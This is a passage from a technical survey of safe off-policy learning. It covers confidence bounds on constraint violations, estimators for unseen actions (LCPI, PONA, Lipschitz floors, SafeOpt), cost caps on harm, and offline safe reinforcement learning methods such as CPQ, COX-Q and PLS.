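Zero violations in 30 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true violation rate up to about 9.5%. At that rate, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, since 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar calculation, the rule of three, which drug-safety researchers use when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. It puts the upper limit on the side effect's rate at three divided by the number of patients, which for 30 gives 10%.

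To show that the violation rate is below 5% in a given setting, the researchers would need 59 runs without a violation. Combining settings gives a more precise estimate, but only of the average rate across them. One-round DEPSUE had no violations in 210 film runs, so its average rate across the seven logging policies is probably below 1.4%, though the rate for one policy could still be much higher than for the others.

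The evidence on five rounds is also limited. Three violations in 30 runs is a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. If the true rate were 5%, three or more violations would occur in 30 runs about 19% of the time, so this result alone doesn't show that DEPSUE exceeds a 5% limit.

Across both experiments combined, five-round DEPSUE had seven violations in 300 runs and one-round DEPSUE had none in 300. If the two versions were equally risky, a split this uneven in favour of one round would occur less than 1% of the time. All seven violations occurred with better logging policies, where the threshold is close to what the trained policies earn. The extra risk may come from the smaller log in each round as well as from the looser constraint.

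Two missing details affect how to read these counts. The first is the value of δ. The paper's Wikipedia table marks methods that violate the constraint more often than δ, and it leaves a violation rate of 2 in 30 unmarked. If the marking is consistent, δ was at least 6.7%, which is looser than the usual 5%.

The paper also doesn't specify whether a multi-round score describes the last policy or an average over all the policies deployed. If it is an average, some policies may have fallen below the threshold without appearing in the violation counts. If it is the last policy, DEPSUE's own rule, which limits only the average, may have allowed some of the counted violations. A separate figure for five-round DEPSUE on the film data shows value and exploration both rising with each deployment, but it doesn't resolve what the summary scores describe.

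### How far the results may carry over

Both experiments used simulated rewards, not live deployments, and bad choices lowered the reward less than they could in practice. Even the worst film policy received 65% of the maximum reward, and a wrong Wikipedia label was still rewarded one time in five. A real service might offer an unseen item that almost nobody wants. HCOPE's bound should still hold in that case, but the average results could be much worse.

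The unseen films were also unusually similar to the logged ones. Kiyohara and colleagues drew both groups at random from the same old catalogue, and the same neural network generated rewards for both from the same features. Real releases may differ in ways the features don't capture. The simulated users' tastes stayed fixed, so the experiments could not test what happens when one month's safety margin no longer applies the next month.

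No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments. The closest later work is by Kishimoto and colleagues, a group that includes four of the DEPSUE paper's five authors. They study policies that choose new actions and average their synthetic results over 200 simulations, many more than in the experiments above. However, they do not test Safe OPG or DEPSUE, they keep the logging policy's randomness setting fixed, and they report average rewards without counting how often a policy falls below a safety threshold.

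## Using action features to judge unseen actions

The lower bound used by Safe OPG and DEPSUE assigns zero reward to every unseen action. This is too pessimistic for most catalogues, because a new song usually shares its genre, singer or length with many songs in the log. Kiyohara and colleagues leave a tighter bound based on such features to future work. We can work out how much exploration that bound would allow before asking how to build it.

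### What a floor on unseen rewards is worth

Suppose a service has good reason to believe that the unseen actions it plans to try earn at least ℓ on average. It gives them a share N of traffic and follows a logged-only policy with lower bound L for the rest. The value of this mixture is at least (1 − N)L + Nℓ, which exceeds the safety threshold C when

N < (L − C) / (L − ℓ).

With ℓ = 0, this is the earlier formula, 1 − C/L. In the ten-action example with the spread logging policy, L is 0.25 and C is 0.19, so a floor of 0.10 raises the largest share of traffic that unseen actions can get from 24% to 40%. With a floor above 0.19, the service could give them all its traffic. The 0.10 floor helps much less when the logging policy is already good. For the good peaked policy, whose threshold is 0.2755, it raises the share from 3.5% to about 5%.

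A wrong floor can cause a violation, and a larger log makes the violation worse. As the log grows, L approaches the best action's true mean of 0.3, and the formula allows a share of 55%. The table shows the true value of the resulting policy when the service assumes a floor of 0.10.

| True mean of the unseen actions | Value with 10,000 records (40% share) | Value with unlimited records (55% share) |
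|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.163 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.135 |

With 10,000 records, the bound on the logged actions is loose enough to offset a moderate mistake about the unseen ones. With unlimited records, the bound is exact and offsets nothing, so the service loses a third of its old value if the unseen actions earn nothing. The error probability δ accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, but not for a false assumption.

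The service could set ℓ from earlier launches. If a new song is comparable to the last 50 releases, it has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of being worse than all of them. Setting aside measurement error, the worst of those 50 averages is therefore a reasonable floor, as long as the service adds the 2% to its error budget. But this method ignores everything the service knows about the particular song.

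### Recombining features from the log

Kishimoto and colleagues describe each action by several discrete features and estimate what the features contribute to the reward. They start from the pseudoinverse estimator, or PI, which earlier researchers developed for slates, where a system chooses several items at once and receives a single reward. Write φ(a) for a list of zeros and ones that marks which feature values action a has. The PI estimate of a policy's value is

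V̂_PI(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) φ(a)ᵀ] Γ⁺(xᵢ) φ(aᵢ) rᵢ.

Γ(x), the average of φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ under the logging policy, is a table of how often each pair of feature values occurs together in context x. Its pseudoinverse, Γ⁺, exists for any table and substitutes for the ordinary inverse. Together they divide credit for each reward among the features, much as a linear regression does. To train a policy, Kishimoto and colleagues use the matching formula for the gradient.

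PI is correct on average if the logging policy uses every feature value with positive probability in every context, and the expected reward is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature. For example, suppose a film service has logged five thumbnails and wants to judge a sixth.

| People shown | Title position | Title size | In the log? | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man and woman | Top | Small | Yes | 0.20 |
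| Man and woman | Bottom | Small | Yes | 0.25 |
| Man and woman | Top | Large | Yes | 0.24 |
| Man and child | Top | Small | Yes | 0.16 |
| Man and child | Bottom | Large | Yes | 0.08 |
| Man and woman | Bottom | Large | No | Unknown |

For the man and woman, moving the title to the bottom adds 0.05 and enlarging it adds 0.04. From these three thumbnails alone, PI would predict 0.29 for the new one. But the man-and-child thumbnail with a large title at the bottom did badly, perhaps because the title covers the faces. PI can't represent this interaction between position and size. If the logging policy shows all five thumbnails equally often, PI fits all five as closely as it can and predicts 0.205.

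Kishimoto and colleagues therefore propose the Local Combination PseudoInverse estimator, or LCPI. It lets a chosen group of features interact freely by giving each combination of their values its own entry in φ(a). If title position and size form the group, the estimate for the new thumbnail is

0.20 + 0.08 − 0.16 = 0.12.

The 0.20 is the reward for the man and woman with a small title at the top. Changing to a large title at the bottom lowered the reward by 0.08 for the man and child, and LCPI assumes that the same change would lower it by the same amount for the man and woman.

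LCPI needs the log to contain every combination of the grouped features, a condition called local combination support. It also assumes local linearity, meaning that features outside the group add to the reward without interacting with anything. A larger group makes local linearity more plausible but requires the log to contain more combinations. With five features of three values each, a group of two requires 9 combinations in every context. A group of all five requires all 243, which leaves no unseen actions.

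These support conditions are not quite sufficient. Suppose the log has only two kinds of title, small at the top earning 0.20 and large at the bottom earning 0.30. Both positions and both sizes appear, but the effect of position can't be separated from the effect of size. If the contributions add up, a small title at the bottom could earn anything from 0 to 0.50, and PI would return 0.25 whatever the true value. The paper's proof that LCPI is unbiased does not account for this case. A service can test for the problem by checking whether the new action's list φ(a) is a weighted sum of the lists for logged actions. The sixth thumbnail passes, with the weights 1, 1 and −1 used above.

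### Blending the new estimate with the old one

LCPI can judge new actions, but it gives up accuracy on logged ones, for which the doubly robust estimator needs no assumption about how features combine. Kishimoto and colleagues' full method, Policy Optimization for Effective New Actions (PONA), blends the two gradients:

∇V̂_PONA = κ ∇V̂_LCPI + (1 − κ) ∇V̂_DR.

κ ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher κ puts more weight on new actions and on local linearity. The service trains a policy for each of several settings of κ and keeps the policy with the highest estimated value on validation data. It can also require the share of new actions to lie between a lower limit ρ_L and an upper limit ρ_U. Checking those limits requires only contexts and the policy, not rewards.

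Choosing κ does need rewards, and Kishimoto and colleagues suggest estimating the policy's value with IPS or the doubly robust estimator. Since IPS counts the rewards of new actions as zero, it will tend to favour a κ that avoids them, however good they are, unless ρ_L prevents this. The doubly robust estimator relies on a reward model for new actions. In either case, the validation records can't be used to check whether LCPI's predictions for new actions are right.

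### How PONA performed

Each of the 200 synthetic simulations had 243 actions, made from five features with three values each, and between 500 and 4,000 logged records. With 2,000 or more records, LCPI was especially good at choosing among new actions, but its overall value was lower than that of a policy trained with the doubly robust gradient. The doubly robust policy never chose a new action. PONA matched that policy overall, and its new actions earned about as much as those chosen by a regression on the features.

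The researchers then added an interaction among all five features, which breaks local linearity. As they strengthened it, LCPI's overall value fell steadily. PONA's value fell less because its tuning shifted weight to the doubly robust gradient. Even in the worst case, PONA chose new actions about as well as the feature regression. PONA is therefore fairly robust on average reward, but part of that robustness comes from relying less on features to judge new actions.

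The experiment on KuaiRec, the video-app dataset, grouped videos into 117 actions using tags and three levels of category, and measured reward as the fraction of a video the user watched. Over 50 simulations, PONA again matched the doubly robust policy overall. Among new actions, it chose much better than the feature regression did, while PI did no better than random choice.

Both tests favoured LCPI in their choice of logged actions. The researchers built the synthetic set to include every combination that LCPI needs, and on KuaiRec they selected logged actions to meet the condition as far as possible. A real catalogue may not meet it. For instance, a singer's first song has a value for "singer" that appears nowhere in the log.

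### From a prediction to a bound

PONA controls how often a policy picks new actions, but it doesn't limit the probability that the policy's value falls below the threshold C. A policy that picks new actions only 5% of the time can still fall below C if those actions fail or if its choices among logged actions are poor. When Kishimoto and colleagues raised ρ_L in one experiment, the share of new actions rose as intended, but the overall value fell.

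A service could still use PONA to choose which unseen actions to give traffic, and then test the resulting policy with HCOPE on held-out records. A policy trained by imitation cannot make that choice. The test would be valid whether or not local linearity holds, because HCOPE would still count unseen actions as zero.

The service has to assume local linearity and allow for sampling error if it wants to replace that zero with a positive lower limit. If it has 2,000 records of each of the five thumbnails, the estimate of 0.12 for the sixth has a standard error of about 0.014, which gives an approximate 95% lower limit of 0.098. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.073. The service would also have to divide δ between this lower limit and the bound L.

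In this example, the features support a floor close to the 0.10 used earlier, but that floor is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. If large titles at the bottom hide more of a couple than of a man and child, the true reward could be well below 0.098, and even unlimited records of the five old thumbnails would not reveal it.

### Assuming that similar actions earn similar rewards

A weaker assumption is that rewards change gradually with features. Let d(a, b) be the distance between two actions' features. The reward function is Lipschitz with constant S if

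|q(a) − q(b)| ≤ S d(a, b) for every pair of actions.

For an unseen action a, each logged action b then gives a floor of q(b) − S d(a, b), and the service can use the highest of these floors.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, apply this idea to contexts. Their method is a form of partial identification, which reports the range of values consistent with the data and the assumptions when the data cannot determine a single value. In the example of the jazz record offered only to jazz fans, it would use the fans' responses to bound those of listeners with similar tastes. But it treats each action separately, so for a song with no logged data in any context, the lower bound is the lowest possible reward, as in HCOPE.

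Judging unseen songs requires a distance that covers actions too. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) measures distance between pairs of situation and action. For a single decision, its lower limit for any pair is the highest value of rᵢ − S dᵢ over all records, where dᵢ is the pair's distance from record i. However, the method assumes that rewards are not random. With yes-or-no rewards, one lucky play would count as a reward of 1 and make every similar song look almost certain to succeed.

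The repair is to start from a lower bound on an average instead of from single rewards. In the ten-action example, L = 0.25 is a lower bound on the best logged action's mean, so an unseen song at distance d from it has a floor of 0.25 − S d. Putting this into the share formula gives

N < (L − C) / (S d) = 0.06 / (S d),

unless the floor is below zero, in which case zero applies. One bound supplies both L and the floor, so the calculation uses no extra error probability.

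| Distance from the best logged song | Floor if S = 1 | Largest share | Floor if S = 2 | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.15 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 60% | 0.05 | 30% |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 40% | 0 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 24% | 0 | 24% |

Doubling S halves the allowed share in some rows, but S cannot be determined from the log. Khan and colleagues explain that the slopes in the data give a lower limit on S, but rewards may change more steeply where there are no data. Finding even this lower limit can take many records. In a test on a biological classification dataset, their fitted reward model was consistent with a constant of 2 in 99.5% of simulated logs with 5,000 records, but in only 10.6% of those with 10,000.

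They recommend asking how large S could be before the decision changes. A service that wants to give 40% of traffic to songs at distance 0.10 would need S to be at most 1.5, and its staff can judge from past releases whether that is plausible. The staff also have to judge the distance measure, because with a long list of features most songs are far from each other and the floors become useless.

Smoothness can narrow the range a great deal when it holds. Khan and colleagues used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, when the site was choosing articles at random. They discarded records to imitate a policy that withheld less promising articles from some visitors, then estimated the value of showing those articles more widely. A plain reward model overestimated the click rate. With S = 1, the smoothness ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than ranges based only on rewards lying between 0 and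 1.

The theorem guarantees that these ranges contain the true value, within any small tolerance, as the log grows indefinitely. It gives no error rate for a log of a given size, so the ranges are not yet a safety test. With eight features, as in the biological dataset, halving the squared error of the estimated limit takes roughly 32 times as much data.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) limits the probability of ending up with a worse policy than the current one. It searches for the policy with the best worst-case value, so the chosen policy departs from the current one only where the data and the assumptions together show an improvement. The method requires a confidence band that holds for all contexts at once. Khan and colleagues found the resulting ranges 43% to 58% wider than their own and called them needlessly loose for evaluation,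 but a service that needs a guarantee has to allow for sampling error at some stage.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a fixed formula advises judges on releasing people before trial. When they gave a low enough weight to the harm of a new violent crime, the method could safely classify more people as lower risk. At a high weight, it kept the existing rule. It also left the formula's bail recommendations unchanged because the data were too noisy.

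### Prices and doses

When an unseen action is a new value of a quantity, such as a price or a dose, the service may know the shape of the response without knowing S. *Policy Learning with New Treatments* (Higbee, 2022) studies an experiment in rural Kenya that offered households a connection to the electrical grid for 0, 15,000, 25,000 or 35,000 shillings. Higbee considers fifteen prices, in steps of 2,500, and assumes that demand falls more and more slowly as the price rises.

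Suppose that 40% of households accept at 15,000 shillings, 20% at 25,000 and 10% at 35,000. Because demand falls as the price rises, acceptance at the untested price of 20,000 must lie between 20% and 40%. The assumption that this fall slows at higher prices narrows the range to between 25% and 30%, before any allowance for sampling error. The upper limit is the midpoint of the acceptance rates at 15,000 and 25,000. The lower limit holds because acceptance drops by one percentage point per thousand shillings between 25,000 and 35,000, and must drop at least that fast at lower prices.

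Higbee's recommended policy gives more than 97% of households a price that the experiment never tried. It minimises the largest possible regret, meaning the loss compared with the best policy under each possible demand curve, but this criterion can accept a policy that might do worse than the current one. Higbee points out that a rule that maximises the worst-case outcome would use a new treatment only if it were certain to beat the old ones. A safety threshold below the current policy's value is more permissive than that rule, because it lets the service try a new price on some households even when that price might do slightly worse.

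Songs have no natural order like prices, so shape assumptions are harder to justify for them.

### Growing a safe set outward

An online learner can use similarity to explore in small steps. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, starts with at least one action that the operator knows to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe a cycle that we can put in terms of actions and rewards:

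1. Fit a Gaussian process, a model that gives each action a predicted reward μ(a) and an uncertainty σ(a), which is larger for actions unlike those already tried.
2. Compute a lower limit μ(a) − βσ(a) for each action, and use the Lipschitz constant to add nearby actions that must also be above the threshold.
3. Within this safe set, pick out the actions that could be the best and those whose results could enlarge the set.
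4. Try the most uncertain of these, then update the model.

In the ten-action example with S = 1, the safe set at first includes songs within 0.06 of the best logged song, because 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19. If the service collects enough records to show that songs at that distance are just as good, the set extends by another 0.06. It never reaches a good song surrounded by bad ones. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) also criticizes SafeOpt as inefficient because it expands in every direction, including those already known to be poor.

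SafeOpt requires the value of each action it tries to be above the threshold, whereas a limit on policy value lets good actions offset bad ones. With S = 1, SafeOpt would at first exclude any song at distance 0.15, while the share formula allows such songs 40% of traffic.

The guarantee also depends on β. One valid choice is

β = ‖q‖ + (R/√v) √(2 ln(det(I + G/v)/δ)),

where R limits the noise, v is the noise variance used in the model, I is the identity matrix and G lists the similarities between the trials so far. The difficult part is ‖q‖, the norm of the unknown reward function, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of replaced β with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently have no way to derive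 a limit on the norm from what they typically know, and reports that a wrong limit led to significant safety violations in experiments.

Researchers have tried several ways around this. Fiedler and colleagues' LoSBO algorithm uses only a Lipschitz constant and a bound on noise to decide what is safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the Lipschitz constant LoSBO needs is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) relies on the Gaussian process's own bounds, with no separate Lipschitz step. The process's length scale, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, then takes the place of S, and someone still has to choose it well.

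Safe sets are better suited to tuning a robot's controller, where each trial gives a fairly precise measurement, than to choosing from a large catalogue with yes-or-no rewards. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 1,000 offers of a song to measure its average reward to within 0.043 with 95% confidence. That margin of error is most of the 0.06 difference between L and C, and the service would have to repeat the offers for each song it used as a stepping stone.

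## Safety limits on harm, and on sequences of decisions

Harm that the reward doesn't record, such as a drug's side effects, needs its own limit. Let y be 1 if a decision leads to a complaint or an adverse event and 0 otherwise. The average of y under the policy must stay below a cap κ with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Why a cautious reward estimate is a reckless cost estimate

The obvious way to estimate the cost is to reuse the importance weights and average wᵢyᵢ over the log. This again counts unseen actions as zero, which was the worst possible reward but is the best possible cost.

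Suppose logged actions lead to complaints 1% of the time and unseen actions 10% of the time. A policy that splits its traffic evenly between the two has a true complaint rate of 5.5%, but its weighted estimate is 0.5% on average. The policy therefore looks half as harmful as the current one when it is five and a half times as harmful. A margin for sampling error doesn't fix this, because the mistake remains however large the log is.

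The HCOPE bound of Thomas and colleagues remains valid for rewards when it underestimates them, but the same underestimate is dangerous for costs because it can make a harmful policy look safe. Clipping the importance weights makes the underestimate larger.

We can avoid this problem by counting harmless decisions instead of harmful ones. The quantity 1 − y can be treated as a reward between 0 and 1, so HCOPE gives a valid lower bound on its average. One minus that bound is an upper limit on the policy's average harm. An unseen action contributes no harmless decisions, which amounts to assuming it always causes harm until someone tries it.

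### The share a cost cap allows

Let c be the certified cost of a policy that picks only logged actions, meaning an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the service gives unseen actions a share N of traffic and follows this policy for the rest, the total cost is at most (1 − N)c + N. That stays within the cap when

N ≤ (κ − c) / (1 − c).

This is the reward-based share formula with 1 − κ as the threshold and 1 − c as the lower bound. With a 2% cap and a certified cost of 1%, the largest share is 0.01/0.99, or about 1%. In the ten-action example, the reward threshold allowed 24%. A service with both limits has to use the smaller share and divide δ between the two bounds.

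Certifying c can be hard when the new policy differs from the logging policy. Suppose every logged action in the ten-action example has a true complaint rate of 0.5%, and the spread logging policy collected 10,000 records. The table compares two ways of computing c at δ = 0.05, using expected values.

| Policy tested | c from harmless decisions | c from weighted costs | Largest share under a 2% cap |
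|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.78% | 0.78% | 1.2% |
| Best logged action only | 8.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The two methods give the same result for the logging policy because all its weights are 1. Each record of the best action has a weight of 8, and nearly all of these records are harmless. The average therefore depends heavily on how many records of that action the log happens to contain, and this noise is much larger than a 2% cap. Weighted costs are almost all zero, so they vary much less.

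Weighting the recorded harm is safe here because the policy being tested picks only logged actions. The analyst must leave the weights unclipped and add the empirical Bernstein margin to the average instead of subtracting it. The share formula then counts the full harm of unseen actions separately. The last column, which uses the better method, shows that switching to the best logged action leaves less room to explore than staying with the old policy, because the service has less evidence about that action's harm.

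### Rare and severe harms

Suppose an adverse event is so serious that the operator allows it in at most one in 10,000 decisions. Even if the operator knew that logged actions never caused it, they could give unseen actions only 0.01% of traffic, because those actions might cause it every time.

The log would also need enough data to support that knowledge. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 decisions without an event to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. With HCOPE's looser bound, it takes about 86,000. At that point c equals the cap, so the service still can't explore.

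Trials accumulate far too slowly to solve the problem. Showing that one new drug meets the same limit would take about 30,000 uses without an event, which would require 300 million decisions if the drug were used in 0.01% of them.

More severe outcomes shrink the share of decisions in which the service can try an unseen action in the same way. If one disastrous outcome is as bad as 1,000 complaints, the worst case for an unseen action is 1,000 rather than 1. With a cap of 0.02 complaints per decision and a certified harm of 0.01, the service could try an unseen action only once in about 100,000 decisions.

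Outside knowledge can change this. If laboratory tests or experience with similar drugs support an upper limit h on the average harm rate of the unseen actions, with h above κ, the share becomes

N ≤ (κ − c) / (h − c).

With a 2% cap and a certified cost of 1%, unseen actions can have an 11% share of decisions if their cost is limited to 10%, or a 25% share if it is limited to 5%. For the event capped at one in 10,000, evidence that the new drug causes it at most once in 1,000 uses would raise the drug's allowed share from 0.01% to 10%, if logged actions never cause the event. A wrong limit can cause a violation, as can a wrong floor on unseen rewards.

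Some recent methods build outside knowledge into training. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) considers logs that contain no unsafe examples, and gives the learner a description of the constraint as well as the data. Such a description can rule out an action that nobody has tried, provided whoever wrote it foresaw the danger.

### Why long sequences loosen the bounds

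A treatment plan or a listening session involves many decisions, each of which can affect the next, and the importance weight of the whole sequence is the product of the weights for each decision. If the logging policy picks between two actions at random and the new policy always picks the same one, only about one 20-step sequence in a million matches the new policy, and that sequence gets a weight of about a million.

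In *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) prove that the mean squared error can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ, where H is the number of decisions, even if the analyst weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point. Self-normalised weighting can also need about 2ᴴ sequences to reduce its error by a constant. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that weighting rewards step by step doesn't always reduce the variance, although they give conditions under which it helps a great deal.

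Exploration adds a further difficulty. If a policy picks an unseen action with probability N at every step, the chance that a 20-step sequence contains none is (1 − N)²⁰. HCOPE gives no credit to the other sequences, so the largest share falls to

N < 1 − (C/L)^(1/H).

When C is 0.19 and L is 0.25 for the average return of a sequence, this is 1.4% per step, compared with 24% for a single decision. Counting the rewards earned before the first unseen action raises it to about 2.7% if rewards are spread evenly over the sequence.

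The service can avoid much of this loss by deciding at the start of each sequence whether to explore. If it follows the certified policy throughout 76% of sequences, it can use unseen actions at any step of the other 24%. The service keeps the same guarantee and logs more unseen actions, but the people in those sequences bear all the risk. The same reasoning applies to a cap on harm. With a 2% cap on harmful sequences and a certified rate of 1%, about 1% of sequences can include unseen actions. If the service instead explores independently at each of 20 steps, it can use them in about one decision in 2,000.

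Guo and colleagues reduce the number of weights by treating fixed routines of several steps as single choices. If the old and new policies use the same routines, each at least J steps long, the worst-case error grows as 2 to the power H/J. In a simulated taxi problem, routines of up to three steps reduced the error by about a factor of ten. The method makes it easier to evaluate a new arrangement of familiar routines, but there is still no data on a routine that contains an unseen action.

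### Predicting costs instead of weighting them

Offline safe reinforcement learning usually avoids long products of weights by predicting costs with a model. Its standard setting is the constrained Markov decision process, in which a policy maximises total reward while keeping expected total cost below a limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common version that also limits how far the policy may move from the logging policy. If this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the logging policy, the limit forbids unseen actions.

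Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limit on distance can also conflict with the cost limit. If the log mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, a policy that stays close to the log may copy both. Their method, CPQ, trains two models called critics, which predict the future reward and the future cost of each action. It has three steps:

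1. A separate network learns what logged actions look like and flags unfamiliar ones. Training pushes their predicted cost above the limit.
2. The reward critic ignores future rewards that depend on actions with predicted costs above the limit, counting them as zero.
3. The policy maximises predicted reward, again counting actions above the cost limit as zero.

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with torque on the joints as the cost. Half of the two million records came from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. CPQ earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and stayed within the cost limit. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the network had wrongly flagged familiar actions.

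How the policy treats unseen actions depends on that network. If the network flags a new action, the policy avoids it, even if the action is good. If it misses one, the predicted cost is a guess, and if that guess is low, the policy can choose the action freely. The theory doesn't guarantee that unseen actions are safe. One theorem shows that training can push the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions above the limit, but it divides by the logging policy's probability of the action, so it covers only actions that policy had some chance of taking. Another shows that the policy's predicted cost ends up within the limit, but the true cost may still exceed it.

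Kiyohara and colleagues mention CPQ when explaining why Safe OPG doesn't use a model for its safety check. They argue that offline data isn't enough to model the constraint accurately when some actions are new.

Later tests also suggest that pessimism about unfamiliar actions is not enough. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) ran CPQ on nine simulated control tasks with a cost limit of 20. CPQ met the limit in eight tasks, but in seven of those it earned little reward or did worse than the worst logged run. In the ninth, its cost was about three times the limit.

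Newer methods still rely on learned estimates, and some also use them after training. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use reward and cost predictions to guide a model that generates action sequences, and report better results than earlier methods across 38 benchmark tasks. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy separately and checks each action it proposes during deployment. This check can stop a dangerous action before it happens, but for an unseen action it still relies on extrapolation from the log.

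### Exploring within a predicted cost budget

Other methods let the learner collect new data and try to control the harm this causes. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) proposes COX-Q, which learns online but also reuses its earlier records. It is designed for continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, and explores by shifting the current policy's action slightly.

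COX-Q first chooses the direction of the shift. If the predicted cost is within the limit, it follows the direction in which an optimistic estimate of reward rises fastest. Otherwise it looks for a direction that doesn't reduce predicted reward or raise predicted cost. It then chooses the size of the shift, which can be at most b/s, where b is the remaining cost budget and s is the rate at which predicted cost rises in that direction. If the budget has run out and the cost would still rise, COX-Q doesn't shift the action. It also adjusts the maximum shift using recently observed costs.

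The cost predictions come from five critics, each estimating a range of possible outcomes. In some tasks, COX-Q discards the lowest estimates because training otherwise tends to favour predictions that are too low.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three simulated driving scenarios, with 2,000 test runs in each. The earlier method ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the cost of data collection, and CAL uses cautious cost estimates.

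| Scenario | Test collisions: COX-Q | ORAC | CAL | Unsafe events in training: COX-Q | ORAC | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 99 | 97 | 186 | 1,665 | 3,215 | 1,544 |
| Intersection | 12 | 18 | 23 | 1,123 | 3,589 | 739 |
| T-junction | 21 | 28 | 36 | 1,794 | 3,837 | 1,675 |

COX-Q had about half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, or fewer, and far fewer collisions than CAL in testing. ORAC's overtaking result is weaker than it looks, because the car ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 runs. But CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in every scenario, and the researchers trained each method only once. COX-Q still needs a simulator for tasks like this, because more than a thousand collisions and other unsafe events per scenario would be unacceptable on a real road.

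In robot tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q kept the cost of data collection near or below its budget, although the paper gives that budget as 5 in one place and 25 in another. In navigation tasks, where costs were rare, the critics underestimated cost early in training and the policies exceeded the budget. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, rather than the way the learner explores, is the main obstacle when costs are sparse. They also state that the theory behind the exploration step assumes accurate cost estimates.

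A slightly larger steering movement is usually similar to one the car has already made. There is no comparable small step to a new drug, so the service can limit how many people receive it but can't make each trial nearly the same as an earlier one.

*RBGA* (2026) also uses a cost budget, for robot hands. It starts with a policy learned offline and uses the remaining budget to help decide when that policy should guide the online learner.

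### Learning offline and tuning a few settings

Provably Lifetime Safe RL, or PLS, changes much less during deployment. Wachi and colleagues first train a policy offline that takes a target total reward and a target total cost as inputs. The policy learns to choose actions that led to similar totals in the log. In principle, an operator could set the cost target to the safety limit and deploy the policy, but the actual cost often differs from the target. In some of their tests the actual cost was above the limit, and in others it was needlessly low.

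PLS therefore keeps the trained network fixed and tunes only the two targets. It starts with a cautious pair that the operator knows to be safe, deploys the policy for a few sequences (20 in the experiments), and measures the reward and cost. It then uses Gaussian processes to expand a safe set of targets, much as SafeOpt does for actions, and searches that set for the highest reward.

One theorem explains why this might work by splitting the gap between target and actual totals into a small bias, a smooth random error that shrinks as the log grows, and a remainder that becomes negligible. It assumes that outcomes are nearly deterministic, the log contains sequences with totals close to the targets, and the network is flexible enough to learn the pattern.

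The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every target pair PLS tries during the whole search has an expected cost within the limit. Errors therefore don't add up over rounds as they do in DEPSUE. However, like SafeOpt, PLS needs a safe starting point, an accurate Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so a single sequence can still exceed the limit. A third theorem shows that PLS finds near-optimal targets, but the resulting policy may be far from optimal.

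PLS kept its average cost within the limit in all nine control tasks, both at a limit of 20 and at 40. Each of the six alternatives exceeded each limit in at least one task. At 20, PLS also earned the highest reward of any safe method in seven tasks. The most informative comparison is with the same type of policy when its cost target is set to the limit. When a four-legged robot had to run in a circle, that policy's cost was 2.23 times the limit. Tuning lowered the cost to 0.77 times the limit and reduced the normalised reward only from 0.47 to 0.41.

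These results come from five runs per method, and Wachi and colleagues departed from the theory by setting the Lipschitz constant to zero. Taken literally, this would mean that one safe pair makes every pair safe, so the protection must have come from the Gaussian process's predictions. They acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur, and their plots show some during the search, followed by quick recoveries.

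PLS also doesn't solve the problem of unseen actions. The ideal policy it learns is a reweighted version of the logging policy, so an action with zero probability under the logging policy keeps zero probability whatever the targets are. A neural network may give such an action a little probability by accident, but the method doesn't estimate whether that is safe.

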